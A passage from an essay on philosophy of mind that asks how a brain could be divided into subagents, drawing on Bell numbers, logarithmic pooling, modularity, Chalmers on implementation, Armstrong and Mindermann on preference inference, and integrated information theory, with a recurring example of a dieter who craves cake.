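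Minsky argued that part of a structure counts as a separate thing only if the relationships inside it have "some significant type of coherency". Before accepting that a section of a brain contains a mind, we would want evidence that what happens inside it is something we would call a mind. The smallest parts would fail this test, just as two bricks don't form a wall. But he thought that the systems for walking, seeing and using language might be as intricate as conscious thought, and that a brain might well contain a society of minds. Several of these minds could share parts without knowing about each other's activities, like tenants whose rooms share a wall.

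So coherence rules out arbitrary lumps of tissue, but it may still allow several divisions, including some whose parts overlap. Minsky also doesn't say which type of coherence matters, or how much of it a mind needs.

### Counting the divisions

Suppose an anatomist treats the brain as ten regions and never splits a region. A partition then puts every region in exactly one group. Three regions have five partitions: all together, all apart, and three in which one region stands alone. To count the partitions of a larger number, consider the last region added. Some *k* of the other *n* regions are not in its group, and those *k* can form groups among themselves in B(*k*) ways. Adding up the possibilities gives

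B(n + 1) = Σ C(n, k) × B(k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*, the sum runs from k = 0 to n, and B(0) = 1. Mathematicians call these the Bell numbers. From one region to ten they run 1, 2, 5, 15, 52, 203, 877, 4,140, 21,147 and 115,975.

Ten brain regions can be partitioned in 115,975 ways, 511 of which divide the brain into exactly two parts. Twenty regions have more than 51 trillion partitions, and many brain atlases have 200 or more regions. Most of these partitions are silly, and nobody would defend a subagent made of one patch of visual cortex and a piece of the cerebellum. But a theory that counts subagents needs a single reason for rejecting the silly partitions and for choosing between the sensible ones.

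### Differences that do no harm

Some of the multiplicity is harmless. In 1980 the philosopher Peter Unger described the "problem of the many". A cloud has no sharp edge, so many droplets might or might not belong to it. Each way of deciding which of these belong gives a slightly different collection of droplets, and each collection has an equally good claim to be the cloud. It seems to follow that the sky contains either an enormous number of clouds or none.

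The circuit that produced the dieter's craving would have a vague boundary too, like a cloud's. If 1,000 neurons at its edge were doubtful cases, there would be 2^1000 slightly different candidate circuits, a number with 302 digits. But all of them would produce the same craving for cake and lead her to make the same phone call. Philosophers disagree about how to count clouds, and whatever answer they settle on will probably work for subagents too. Neuroscientists can do their work without that answer, as weather forecasters already do.

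Rival partitions are a more serious problem, because they assign different goals or a different number of agents. The amount of tissue two partitions assign differently is a poor guide to whether they are rivals. Whether the patient BT was one thinker or two may have depended on about a centimetre of fibres. By contrast, moving a large store of shared memories from one group to another might not change any goal.

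### One set of choices, many sets of subagents

The clearest proof that rival divisions exist concerns behaviour. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, represent an agent as a list of probabilities, one for each possible outcome, with higher probabilities for outcomes the agent favours more. They developed the theory mainly for language models, but describe humans as the standard example of agents with several drives.

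Subagents combine by what statisticians call logarithmic pooling:

P(o) = (1/Z) × P₁(o)^β₁ × P₂(o)^β₂ × … × Pₙ(o)^βₙ

Here P(o) is the probability the whole assigns to outcome *o*, and P₁ to Pₙ are the probabilities its members assign to it. The weights β add up to 1, and Z rescales the results so that they also add up to 1. With two equally weighted members, P(o) is the square root of the product of their probabilities for *o*, rescaled.

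Lee and colleagues prove that any agent that gives every outcome some chance can be expressed as a pool of two or any larger number of subagents, all different from each other and from the whole. For two equally weighted subagents, we can pick any positive multiplier for each outcome, then multiply the whole's probabilities by these multipliers to get one subagent and divide by them to get the other. The multipliers cancel when the subagents combine.

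Suppose the dieter eats cake on 50 per cent of evenings, fruit salad on 30 per cent and crackers on 20 per cent. Doubling the weight of cake for one member and halving it for the other divides her into two members who disagree about cake. Making the same change to crackers instead divides her into two who disagree about crackers.

| | Cake | Fruit salad | Crackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dieter | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
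| Divided over cake: the cake-lover | 0.667 | 0.2 | 0.133 |
| Divided over cake: the fruit-lover | 0.333 | 0.4 | 0.267 |
| Divided over crackers: the cracker-lover | 0.417 | 0.25 | 0.333 |
| Divided over crackers: the cracker-hater | 0.556 | 0.333 | 0.111 |

To check the division over cake:

cake: √(0.667 × 0.333) = 0.471

fruit salad: √(0.2 × 0.4) = 0.283

crackers: √(0.133 × 0.267) = 0.189

These add up to 0.943, and dividing each by 0.943 gives 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The division over crackers gives the same three numbers.

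These two divisions are incompatible. If the dieter is divided over cake, one of her subagents would rather have fruit salad, whereas if she is divided over crackers, both subagents put cake first and neither favors the diet. A friend who saw only what she ate could watch for years without finding out which division was true. Other multipliers give infinitely many more pairs of subagents. To divide her into more than two subagents, one can choose every multiplier but the last freely, then set the last to cancel the combined effect of the others.

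Finding one real subagent would not always determine the others. If the cake-lover has half the weight and there is only one other member, that member has to be the fruit-lover. But Lee and colleagues prove that when some members are fixed, two or more new ones can always account for the rest, so if two members share the remaining half, there are again infinitely many possible pairs.

### What the theorem does not show

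This result is about outputs, and an agent here is only something that gives each outcome a probability. A loaded die does that too, though it perceives nothing and pursues nothing. Lee and colleagues say that their results don't require the components to be identifiable as particular circuits. The dieter's choices may be compatible with many sets of subagents while her brain contains only one of them, or none.

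If the members were circuits, an experiment might tell the divisions apart. Suppose that disabling one member left the other in control. With the cake-lover disabled, the dieter would have cake a third of the time. On the division over crackers, she would have it 42 or 56 per cent of the time, depending on which member was disabled. So the theorem shows that no method can identify subagents from a record of choices alone, but it doesn't rule out identifying them with evidence from the brain.

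Lee and colleagues also consider a stricter kind of group, in which every member gains by joining. A member scores each outcome by the logarithm of the probability she gives it, and gains if her average score is higher under the group's probabilities than under her own:

gain = Σ P(o) log Pᵢ(o) − Σ Pᵢ(o) log Pᵢ(o)

With natural logarithms, the cake-lover loses 0.23 and the fruit-lover loses 0.003. The cracker-lover gains 0.004, but the cracker-hater loses 0.13. The stricter requirement therefore excludes both divisions of the dieter.

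It allows some groups. Suppose one subagent gives cake and two other snacks probabilities of 0.9, 0.08 and 0.02, and another gives them 0.9, 0.02 and 0.08. Both strongly prefer cake but rank the other two snacks in opposite order. Pooling their probabilities gives 0.918, 0.041 and 0.041, and each subagent gains about 0.016. Each gets cake slightly more often than it would alone, which outweighs getting its least favourite snack more often.

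When there are only two outcomes, such as cake and no cake, Lee and colleagues prove that two different subagents can never both gain. They also show that in some groups, no choice of weights lets every member gain. Even so, requiring every member to gain doesn't leave only one possible division. If all the members of a group gain, one can alter them slightly, in ways that cancel out, and they will all still gain. It is also unclear why a brain's subagents should have to gain, since a circuit can't leave a brain the way a person can leave a club that does her no good. The dieter's two sides are interesting partly because each seems to be worse off because of the other.

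### Many ways to cut a network

Connections inside the brain might settle what behaviour can't. Researchers often look for groups of regions with many links inside them and few between them, which they call communities. The most popular score for a division of this kind is modularity:

Q = Σ [ eᵢ/m − (dᵢ/2m)² ]

The sum is over the groups. Here *m* is the number of links in the whole network, eᵢ is the number of links inside group *i*, and dᵢ is the number of link ends in that group. The squared term is roughly the share of links that would fall inside the group by chance, so a high Q means that more links fall inside the groups than chance would predict.

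Good, de Montjoye and Clauset (2009), in *The performance of modularity maximization in practical contexts*, examined a ring of 24 clusters. Each cluster has five nodes, all linked to each other, and a single link joins it to the next cluster. That makes 264 links. The natural division has 24 groups, but pairing neighbouring clusters scores higher:

24 separate clusters: 240/264 − 24 × (1/24)² = 0.8674

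12 pairs: 252/264 − 12 × (1/12)² = 0.8712

There are two ways to pair the clusters around the ring, and they score exactly the same even though they have no pair in common. With fewer than 22 clusters, keeping them separate would score higher. So whether two neighbours count as one group depends on how many other clusters there are, even if nothing about the two neighbours changes. If subagents were communities in this sense, growth in one part of the dieter's brain could merge two agents in another part.

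Even when the natural division scores highest, many others come close. Good and colleagues show that if a network has *k* sparsely linked groups of similar size, merging two of them lowers Q by at most 2/k², or 0.005 for 20 groups. The number of close-scoring divisions is at least 2^(k−1), when the groups form a string, and can reach the *k*th Bell number, when every group has links to every other. For 20 groups, the range is from 524,288 to more than 51 trillion. It therefore becomes harder to say which division is best as the number of modules grows.

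Divisions that score almost equally well can differ greatly. Good and colleagues sampled high-scoring divisions of a bacterium's chemical network, which has 482 nodes and 1,223 links. Almost half the disagreement between the divisions was about which nodes belonged to the two largest groups. *Identifying robust features of community structure in complex networks* (2024) describes a similar problem in a small network, a karate club with 34 members. A standard method returns different divisions of similar quality there, depending on the random number that starts the search.

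Researchers still use modularity, and *A Survey of Community Detection from an Operations Research Perspective* (2026) treats the near-ties as a reason for caution rather than a defect that invalidates it. *Constrained Enumeration Reveals Hidden Optima and Precision-Dependent Degeneracy in Modularity-Based Community Detection* (2026) found that in a real network with links of varying strength, the best divisions shared a stable core and differed in the parts around it. If brains are similar, every good division would group certain regions together, and only the placement of the others would be in dispute. There would then be far fewer than 115,975 equally good divisions, but there may still be more than one.

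### What brain maps disagree about

Brain studies have the same problem, and they also disagree about what to measure. *Assessing imbalance in signed brain networks* (2025) divided brain networks into groups of regions. Two regions had a positive link if their activity tended to rise and fall together, and a negative link if it tended to move in opposite directions. One criterion for dividing the networks was to minimise "frustration", meaning negative links within groups and positive links between them. Another was a statistical score that balances how well a division fits the data against how complicated it is. For two of the three ways of building the networks, the most common number of groups was two by the first criterion and six or seven by the second. For the third, minimising frustration gave more groups than the statistical score did.

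The sizes of the groups vary too. *Heuristic and exact modularity optimization with size-constrained communities* (2026) compares two well-known atlases. In the Brainnetome atlas, the smallest cluster contains 6 of the 246 regions and the largest contains 34, or about 2 and 14 per cent. In the Schaefer atlas, the figures are 12 and 46 out of 200, or 6 and 23 per cent. To set limits for its own network of 1,015 nodes, the paper averages these percentages, which gives communities of between 43 and 187 nodes. Averaging is a sensible practical choice here, but it would not be an acceptable way to count agents.

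Communities can also cross the brain's large anatomical divisions. *The global communication pathways of the human brain transcend the cortical-subcortical-cerebellar division* (2025) reports five communities, one of them with only three regions, and plots how the number changes with a setting the researchers choose. Researchers use many different maps, so *A network correspondence toolbox for quantitative evaluation of novel neuroimaging results* offers a way to measure how much a network on one map overlaps with those on 16 widely used atlases. Atlases differ substantially in resolution, labels and boundaries, so *Replicability of Functional Brain Networks* fits several of them to one common set of networks.

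Some of these maps differ without conflicting. The seven communities on one map may be subdivisions of the two on another, and a map of nerve fibres needn't match a map of activity. But anyone who looked for subagents by first finding the brain's most self-contained parts would get a different list of candidates from each map. No one has shown that the communities on any of these maps have goals.

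### Does a wall run a word processor?

A much more sweeping argument would make every division of the brain equally good. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, the philosopher John Searle (1990) claimed that the wall behind him was running the word processor Wordstar, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules has the same structure as the program. He added that a big enough wall would be running every program, including any that a brain runs. If he was right, the dieter's brain runs a program with one agent, a program with two quarrelling agents and a program with 20.

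Hilary Putnam had given a detailed version in 1988, and *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers 1996) sets it out step by step. The example uses a simple machine that alternates between two states, A and B, and a rock observed from 12:00 to 12:07. The rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because outside influences keep changing it. We can therefore label its states during the first, third, fifth and seventh minutes "A", and its states during the other three minutes "B". The rock then goes through ABABABA, just as the machine does. We can match the rock in the same way to any machine that takes no inputs.

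Chalmers replied that the rock only happened to go through the right sequence. A real machine in state A would go to B however it got into A, whereas a lorry passing at 12:03 could have put the rock into a state with no label. A real machine also has rules for states it didn't enter this time, and the labels on the rock supply none. So whether a system runs a program depends partly on what it would have done in other circumstances.

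He then showed that this reply isn't enough by itself. A system that contains a reliable clock and a dial with enough settings runs every machine without inputs, because such a machine only follows a fixed sequence. Adding inputs helps, but a system that also records everything it receives can still imitate any machine with the same outward behaviour. If two people who behaved alike each carried a dial and a video camera, they would then run the same programs.

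Chalmers therefore also required each part of the program to correspond to a separate region of the physical system, and those regions to affect each other as the program specifies. An impostor could meet this requirement only if every part recorded the state of every other part. With three parts, the records would triple in length at each step, and after 100 steps they would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times longer, which is more than any wall could hold. Chalmers admits that his definition still includes impostors of impossible size and may exclude some real computers whose parts move around in memory.

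Searle thought a tighter definition might rule out the wall. His deeper objection was that nothing is a 0 or a 1 until somebody treats it that way. Chalmers accepts that people choose how to describe a system, but says they don't determine whether the system fits the description. This seems right for the dieter. Her friend can choose to describe her as running a program with two agents, but that choice doesn't affect whether her neurons would respond as the program requires.

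In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) relied on the weaker claim that every open system goes through the states of a given program on one particular run. He used it to argue that feelings can't be explained by what a system's states do. Even if this argument succeeds, the claim doesn't undermine a theory of agents, because goal-directedness depends on how behaviour would change if its consequences changed, and a record of one run doesn't contain that information.

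### Two programs in one device

The reply to Putnam and Searle still allows a brain to run more than one program. Chalmers says that one computer can run several programs at once, and that one piece of matter might support two minds. Shagrir, in *Computation, implementation, cognition*, gives a harder case, in which the same physical parts run two different programs by doing the same things.

His device has two inputs and one output, each with a low, middle or high voltage. The output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and middle otherwise. Suppose each input is a vote on whether the dieter should eat, and the output is the decision. We can count only a high voltage as "yes", or both middle and high.

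| Inputs | Output | If only high is "yes" | If middle is also "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | no + no = no | no + no = no |
| low, high | middle | no + yes = no | no + yes = yes |
| middle, middle | middle | no + no = no | yes + yes = yes |
| high, high | high | yes + yes = yes | yes + yes = yes |

On the first reading, both voters have to agree, so each has a veto, as in Wentworth's committee. On the second, either voter can start a meal alone. Both readings fit every combination, including ones that never come up, so appealing to other circumstances can't rule out either. Shagrir describes other devices that can be combined with this one into large systems that run two quite different programs of equal complexity.

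Shagrir grants that his device also fits a finer description with three voltages, from which both readings follow. He doesn't claim that ordinary objects support two readings in this way, and there is no evidence that brains do. Connecting the output to a hand might also favour one reading, since a middle voltage either moves the hand to the cake or doesn't. Shagrir replies that a middle voltage could produce a small movement, and somebody would have to decide whether that counts.

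### The rivals that remain

Chalmers's reply rules out divisions that depend on labelling the brain's states after the event. It doesn't rule out divisions that differ by only a few neurons, but these cause no problem. Agents can also be nested inside larger ones without conflict, as a department is within a company. The problem comes from divisions that cut across each other, as Minsky's front and back halves cut across his left and right ones, and that are consistent with everything an experiment could reveal about the parts.

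Suppose the dieter's brain has four circuits, each of which adjusts its methods when they fail:

| | Morning | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Food | wants to lose weight | wants cake |
| Company | wants solitude | wants a party |

Suppose also that each circuit is linked equally strongly to the other circuit in its row and the other in its column, and more weakly to the one diagonally opposite. Grouping the circuits by column gives a morning agent and a night agent, much like Schelling's alternating selves. Grouping them by row gives a food agent and a company agent, whose preferences change during the day. Both groupings cut links of the same total strength and predict the same behaviour.

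Both groupings give two agents, but the agents want different things. The night agent wants cake and a party and never wants to lose weight, while the food agent wants cake at one hour and a smaller waist at another, and has no preference about parties. Destroying the circuit that produces the desire for cake would stop the telephone calls at ten o'clock, as supporters of both groupings would have predicted.

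## Can anything single out one division as the right one?

The two groupings of the dieter's four circuits imply the same result for destroying the cake circuit, but they might imply different results for other experiments, because the parts of one agent should help each other at least some of the time. Suppose a researcher blocks the dieter's calls to her friend. If the cake and party circuits form a night agent, the party circuit might start helping to get the cake, for instance by getting the dieter to invite her friend round and ask for the key in person. If the cake and weight circuits form a food agent, the weight circuit might compromise, and the dieter might buy one small cake in the morning so that she doesn't go looking for a large one at night.

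Either result would favour one grouping, but not conclusively, because separate agents also cooperate when it suits them. More generally, Kenton and colleagues say that if a system makes two decisions that it can think about independently, no experiment can show whether one agent makes both or a separate agent makes each. They get round this by assuming that only separate agents reason about their decisions independently. If the dieter's choices about cake had no bearing on her choices about parties, their method would count two agents only because of that assumption.

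### Disabling part of the brain

Lee, Kondor and Ngo's theorem does not rule out evidence from experiments that disable one supposed subagent. Figner and colleagues came close to such an experiment by applying magnetic pulses to the left lateral prefrontal cortex, which made people choose immediate money more often without changing how they rated the rewards. Live Science's *Seat of Temptation Found in the Brain* reports that the effect, compared with pulses to the right side or a sham, appeared in choices such as $20 today or $30 in two weeks. There was no real difference when both sums were delayed, as with $20 in two weeks or $30 in four.

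Suppose the brain contains a patient agent and an impatient one, and the left lateral prefrontal cortex belongs to the patient agent. Disrupting this region should make people choose immediate money more often, and it did. But it should probably also have made delayed money seem less attractive, because the agent that values it was partly disabled. People's ratings stayed the same, as we would expect if there is only one agent and this region helps her act on her own valuations.

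So the experiment slightly favours one agent. Someone who believes there are two could reply that the patient agent valued the delayed money as much as ever and had only lost some of its control over the answers. The choices between two delayed sums don't help to decide between these views, because an impatient agent might care only about money it can have today, and a single agent might need the region's help only when something tempts her.

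Kapetaniou and Soutschek (2025), in *Beyond impulse control*, offer a third reading. They doubt that the region restrains impulses at all, because people who are good at holding back a response in laboratory tests are hardly more patient about money, whereas people with better working memory are. They propose instead that the prefrontal cortex maintains and updates the value of distant rewards, though it is then puzzling that the pulses did not change people's ratings. They also describe a way to combine the one-system and two-system accounts. The striatum might respond more to immediate rewards and the prefrontal cortex more to delayed ones, while the prefrontal cortex strengthens the striatum's response to delayed rewards. It is hard to say how many agents there would be on this combined account.

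The experimental evidence is also mixed. *Beta-Band Stimulation of Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex Through tACS Alters Mental Time Travel* reports that stimulating part of the same region with a weak alternating current did not change how steeply people discounted delayed rewards. Moro, Saccenti and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Correlates of Delay Discounting in the Light of Brain Imaging*, observe that imaging and lesion studies often seem to contradict each other even when their methods are comparable. Lakhani, Souther and colleagues (2026), in *A meta-analysis of neural systems underlying delay discounting*, pooled 80 imaging studies and found that comparing impulsive with patient choices did not reliably give the expected results, while activity that tracked how much people valued a reward was much more consistent. If a different agent took charge for each kind of choice, we would expect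 the comparison between choices to show it, unless scanners are too coarse to tell the two agents apart.

Even when removing a part disrupts only one behavior, the part may not be specific to that behavior. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* describes removing a processor's transistors one at a time and checking which video games it could still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, removing any one of another 1,560 stopped every game, and removing any one of a few others stopped only one game. A careless researcher might conclude that a transistor needed only for Donkey Kong is specific to that game. The paper calls this conclusion "grossly misleading", because each transistor helps with something simple, such as adding numbers, that one game happens to need. Similarly, a brain region whose loss makes the dieter impatient could do some small job,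 such as keeping a number in mind, that has no particular connection with patience.

Interventions can therefore count against a partition only after its supporters have said what each agent's tissue does. Many partitions would probably fail if their supporters did this. Without such claims, no experiment can refute a partition, but a neuroscientist can also learn very little about the brain from it.

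### The shortest description

If several partitions fit the experimental results, one could choose the simplest. A standard measure of simplicity adds the bits needed to state a model to the bits needed to list its errors. Unlike Dennett's test in *Real Patterns*, this method compares the descriptions with each other.

Here is an invented example, in which each description covers the same record of the dieter's behaviour.

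| Description | Bits for the model | Bits for its errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 400 | 1,000 | 1,400 |
| Two agents, morning and night | 650 | 600 | 1,250 |
| Two agents, food and company | 655 | 598 | 1,253 |
| Three agents | 900 | 590 | 1,490 |

Describing a second agent takes about 250 bits and reduces the bits needed to record errors by about 400. A third agent takes another 250 bits and reduces them by only about ten more. Two agents therefore fit best under this method by a wide margin, but the two ways of dividing the brain into two agents score almost the same.

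By the usual convention, each extra bit makes a description half as probable, so a model 3 bits shorter than its rival is favored by odds of eight to one. But a model's length depends on the language used to write it, and a language with a shorter expression for "company" than for "morning" could easily reverse the result.

More data won't necessarily help. Suppose the researcher watches the dieter for longer and each model goes on making errors at the same rate:

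twice the data: 650 + 1,200 = 1,850 for morning and night, 655 + 1,196 = 1,851 for food and company

three times the data: 650 + 1,800 = 2,450 for morning and night, 655 + 1,794 = 2,449 for food and company

The description with food and company agents is now shorter by one bit. With 40 times the data, the three-agent description is shorter than both, at 24,500 bits against 24,575 and 24,650. A longer record can reasonably justify a more detailed model, but watching the dieter for longer doesn't add an agent to her brain. If she really has a fixed number of agents, the method can at best approach that number.

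Kenton and colleagues point out that compression is also of little use when a system has few options. The rule for a single yes-or-no choice is already so short that mentioning a goal can't shorten it. Finding subagents this way requires a rich record of behaviour, which is easier to get for a whole person than for a circuit.

### Desires or irrationality?

Simplicity has a deeper problem, which concerns what the agents want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked how an observer could work out someone's preferences if she doesn't always pursue them rationally. They describe a person by a reward function R, which scores what she does in each situation, and a planner p, which turns those scores into behaviour. The planner contains all her good sense and all her biases. If π is her policy, which settles what she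 does in every situation, then a planner and a reward fit her when

p(R) = π

This equation doesn't restrict R at all, even for an observer who knows the dieter's policy perfectly. Whatever reward function the observer proposes, some planner turns it into her actual behaviour. One such planner ignores the reward and always has her lock the cupboard in the morning and ring at ten.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that some of the absurd pairs are among the simplest. In one, the dieter wants nothing and her planner produces her behaviour anyway. In another, she gets a reward for doing whatever she does in each situation, so she is perfectly rational whether she locks the cupboard or asks for the key. In a third, she gets a penalty for everything she does and always chooses what she likes least.

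These pairs are simple because a short program can build each of them from the dieter's policy. Any sensible pair must contain enough information to produce that policy, since applying its planner to its reward does so. So an absurd pair need be only slightly longer than the shortest pair that fits. A sensible pair probably has to contain much more information than the policy does. For example, people will pay different amounts for the same thing after seeing an irrelevant number, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's biases would have to include such details. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that sensible pairs need this extra information, and they support the conjecture with informal arguments.

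Every sensible pairing of desires and planning also has a mirror image, in which both are reversed. If the dieter wants to lose weight and pursues this fairly well until evening, the mirror image is that she wants to gain weight but plans so badly that she locks up the cake every morning. This description fits her behavior equally well and takes only a few more bits to write down.

A possible reply to part of this is that the shortest program for the dieter's behaviour might work by applying a planner to her desires. Each absurd pair would then contain the sensible pair plus some extra instructions, so the sensible pair would be the shortest. But it would be shorter by only a little, like the 3 bits in the invented example, and the difference would depend on the language. Armstrong and Mindermann note that one can always invent a language in which a favoured pair is a single symbol. The shortest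 program for a person's behaviour also might not represent desires.

Their argument concerns a single agent, but it applies equally to partitions, because a partition assigns each member desires and a way of planning. An observer can replace any member with its mirror image without changing what that member does. A partition with two members therefore has four versions, and one with ten has 1,024, all with descriptions of about the same length. So even if the division into morning and night agents had a description hundreds of bits shorter than its rivals, this wouldn't show that the night agent wants cake.

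The result also affects how many agents we count. The telephone call at ten could be a lapse by one agent who plans badly at night, or a rational move by a second agent who wants cake. The first description needs bits to specify a bias, and the second needs them to specify another set of desires. Which description is shorter may depend more on the language they are written in than on the dieter.

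Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs assumptions about which desires are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They call these normative assumptions, and observation can't supply them. They think people must already share many of them, because people often agree about what others want. The dieter's friend, for example, assumes that someone who locks a cupboard every morning isn't trying and failing to get fat. But such assumptions vary between cultures, and an argument sometimes changes people's minds about which choice is rational.

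*Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* uses the result to distinguish predicting what someone will do from finding out what she wants so that others can help her get it. A short description may be enough for prediction. Finding out what the subagents want also requires assumptions about desire, and these may well favour one partition over another before anyone has looked at the brain.

### Counting only complete minds

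A stricter rule would eliminate most partitions without comparing their lengths. In *Individuating minds and agents*, a chapter of *The Unity of the Mind*, Brooks (1994) proposes that one mind is roughly one realisation of the "mind blue-print", the organisation that makes something a mind. If only complete realisations count, a system that lacks part of this organisation isn't a separate mind, however skilfully it pursues a goal. Schechter's requirement that a thinker be complex enough to think by itself has a similar effect.

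None of the dieter's four circuits would qualify, alone or in pairs, because each relies on the rest of her brain for sight, memory and much else. The dieter would have one mind, so there would be no need to choose between dividing it into morning and night halves and dividing it into food and company halves.

Brooks accepts that we don't know enough to examine a structure and tell whether it realises a mind. If we didn't already know that brains animate people, we wouldn't be tempted to think a brain in a vat was a mind. So we have to verify claims about the number of minds indirectly. In practice that probably means using behaviour, which failed to separate the partitions.

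An agent also doesn't have to be a complete mind. A bacterium pursues food without having anything like one, and a circuit in the dieter's brain might pursue cake in the same way. Someone who asks whether she contains subagents is asking about systems of that kind, so telling her that they aren't complete minds doesn't answer her question.

The rule also counts too many systems as minds. The dieter's brain without one neuron still has the organisation of a mind, and so does her brain without a different neuron. After split-brain surgery, Schechter's R and L might each be complete while sharing a brainstem. A rule that counts realisations therefore needs a further rule for overlapping systems.

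### Keeping only the highest score

Integrated information theory has such a rule, although it is a theory of consciousness and not of agency. It gives each system a score, Φ (phi), which roughly measures how much the system's parts affect one another as a whole, beyond what they would do separately. Under the theory's exclusion principle, only the highest-scoring of several overlapping systems has experiences. If removing one neuron from the dieter's brain lowers the score slightly, the brain without that neuron is not counted, and neither are the billions of other near-copies.

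The neuroscientist Christof Koch applied the rule to split-brain surgery in an abstract for the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's *Network Integrity and Disconnection Syndromes* (2026). Suppose, with invented numbers, that a patient's whole cortex scores 7.1, her left hemisphere 7.0 and her right hemisphere 6.0. The whole cortex has the highest score, so she has one mind. As the surgeon cuts, the score of the whole falls, until severing a few more fibres takes it to 6.9. The left hemisphere now has the highest score, and the right hemisphere scores higher than anything else that doesn't overlap with the left. According to Koch, her single mind splits into two at that moment.

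Koch thinks the recent patients support this, since BT seems to have kept one mind, whereas patients with complete cuts seem to have two. But a gradual change would fit BT equally well, and in the same session Edward de Haan argued again that a complete cut does not produce two agents. Nobody can yet calculate Φ for a human brain, so nobody knows whether BT's remaining fibres keep the Φ of the whole brain above that of each half.

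The exclusion rule also makes a system's status depend on what happens outside it. Suppose a network in the dieter's left hemisphere scores 5.0, and a larger system that combines it with a distant region scores 5.1. Under the rule, only the larger system is conscious. If damage to the distant region lowers the larger system's score to 4.9, and no other system scores higher than the network, the network becomes conscious by itself, even though nothing inside it has changed. The damaged neurons could even have been silent, because Φ depends on what neurons could do as well as on what they are doing.

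A defender of the rule could accept this, since a town can become the largest in its county simply because another town shrinks. But being the largest town is purely a matter of comparison with other towns, and having an experience doesn't seem to be.

One could apply the rule to agents and keep only the most goal-directed of several overlapping systems. This would give a definite answer more often than counting every system that predicts well. But the answer would depend on the measure of goal-directedness, and MacDermott and colleagues' measure already depends on which effects the researcher considers. The rule also couldn't choose between the two groupings of the dieter's circuits if they scored the same.

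### Letting agents overlap

Luke Roelofs, in *Composite Subjectivity and Psychological Conflict*, sees no need to choose one division as the right one. Jekyll and Hyde, the respectable doctor and the villain of Stevenson's story, could both be present in one body all the time, with no secrets from each other. If someone pricked the body's finger, a single pain would make Hyde want revenge and make Jekyll wonder why anyone would do such a thing. They would seem to be one subject because they share so much information, but also two because their desires are so opposed.

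A theory that sets one threshold for unity has to count Jekyll and Hyde as either one subject or two. Either choice ignores something important about the case, and a slightly higher or lower threshold would often be just as reasonable. Roelofs recommends counting Jekyll, Hyde and the pair as three subjects. On this view, a set of mental states that meets a fairly low standard of unity makes up a subject, and subsets that meet a higher standard make up further subjects within it.

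Roelofs thinks ordinary inner conflict differs from this only in degree. A person usually considers all her desires, decides, and follows her decision, but some desires resist, like political parties that won't abide by a vote in parliament. The dieter's craving could belong to a cluster of states that is more unified than she is as a whole, in which case the cluster would be a subject too. Roelofs adds that thinking of the craving this way may have no practical use, and could do harm if it made her more divided.

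If the strength of their links is a fair guide to their unity, each row and each column of the dieter's four circuits is more unified than all four together. All five groups would then count: the food, company, morning and night pairs, and the whole. The two groupings would no longer contradict each other, because her desire for cake could belong to both the food pair and the night pair.

This removes the contradiction, but the friend who holds the key still has to decide whose request to honour, and there are now five possible claimants. Roelofs treats what to do about component subjects as a further question. Ten brain regions also form 1,023 groups of one or more, so we again need a threshold for how much more unified than the whole a group must be to count.

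A neuroscientist also shouldn't expect to find these subjects by dividing up brain tissue. Roelofs warns that a person's psychology and her brain may each be composite in its own way, and that the clusters in one may not match the components of the other. The dieter could have a night-time self that doesn't correspond to any circuit or group of circuits.

### No exact number

The question may also sometimes have no exact answer. In *Introspection in Group Minds, Disunities of Consciousness, and Indiscrete Persons*, Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2023) imagine a computer called Aleph that orbits a planet and stays in constant contact with 200 robots on the ground. If Aleph does all the thinking and the robots only send it pictures, there is one mind. If the robots do all the thinking and Aleph just passes on their messages, there are 200. If all 201 machines think for themselves and exchange brief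 messages, there are 201.

In an intermediate case, a robot might form a plan to pick one flower, with a strength of 3.4, while Aleph sends it a plan to pick another, with a strength of 2.6. The robot follows the stronger plan, whichever source it came from. With enough connections like this, it is unclear whether Aleph and the robot are two minds negotiating or one mind making a decision. An engineer could add the connections one at a time, and Schwitzgebel and Nelson find it hard to believe that a single extra connection would turn 201 minds into one.

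They consider the reply that the system might change suddenly, as water does when it freezes. That could happen, but only if the machines started working very differently at exactly the right point, and there is no reason to think every such system would. Someone could instead hold that the number of minds changes suddenly although the machines work almost exactly as before. Nobody would notice such a change, because no robot would report having split off from the others and the whole system would answer questions about itself in much the same way.

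This second reply resembles Koch's prediction about the surgeon and faces the same objection. Losing a few fibres would turn one mind into two, but it might not change what the patient could say or do to a comparable degree.

Schwitzgebel and Nelson imagine that each of the 200 robots has 999,999 experiences that arise in shared hardware and one private experience, such as a barely noticeable circle at the edge of its vision. A switch then turns off the private experiences. If this merges the robots into one mind, a tiny change in experience has removed 199 minds. If it doesn't, 200 minds now have exactly the same experiences, produced by the same hardware, and it is hard to say what makes them 200 minds rather than one.

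The argument assumes that minds are separate or united because of how information flows between them. It also assumes that vague terms have genuine borderline cases, whereas some philosophers think they have exact boundaries that nobody can discover. If both assumptions are right, split-brain patients and people with dissociative identity disorder might have neither exactly one mind nor exactly two. Schechter would then not need to say exactly how much direct interaction makes two thinkers one. Schwitzgebel and Nelson suggest that even typical minds may be somewhat indefinite.

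Indeterminacy helps less with the dieter's four circuits, where none of the links is borderline and both groupings give exactly two agents. One could say that it is indeterminate which two agents she contains. Some claims would still be true, because on either grouping an agent in her wants cake at ten at night. But on one grouping that agent also wants a party, and on the other it wants to be thin by morning, so calling the matter indeterminate does not help anyone who needs to know what the agent wants.

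### Agents relative to a frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) claim in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that a system is an agent only relative to a frame of reference. They divide Barandiaran and colleagues' definition of agency into four conditions: the system has a boundary, is the source of its actions, has a goal and adapts. They argue that whether a system meets each condition depends on a choice the observer makes.

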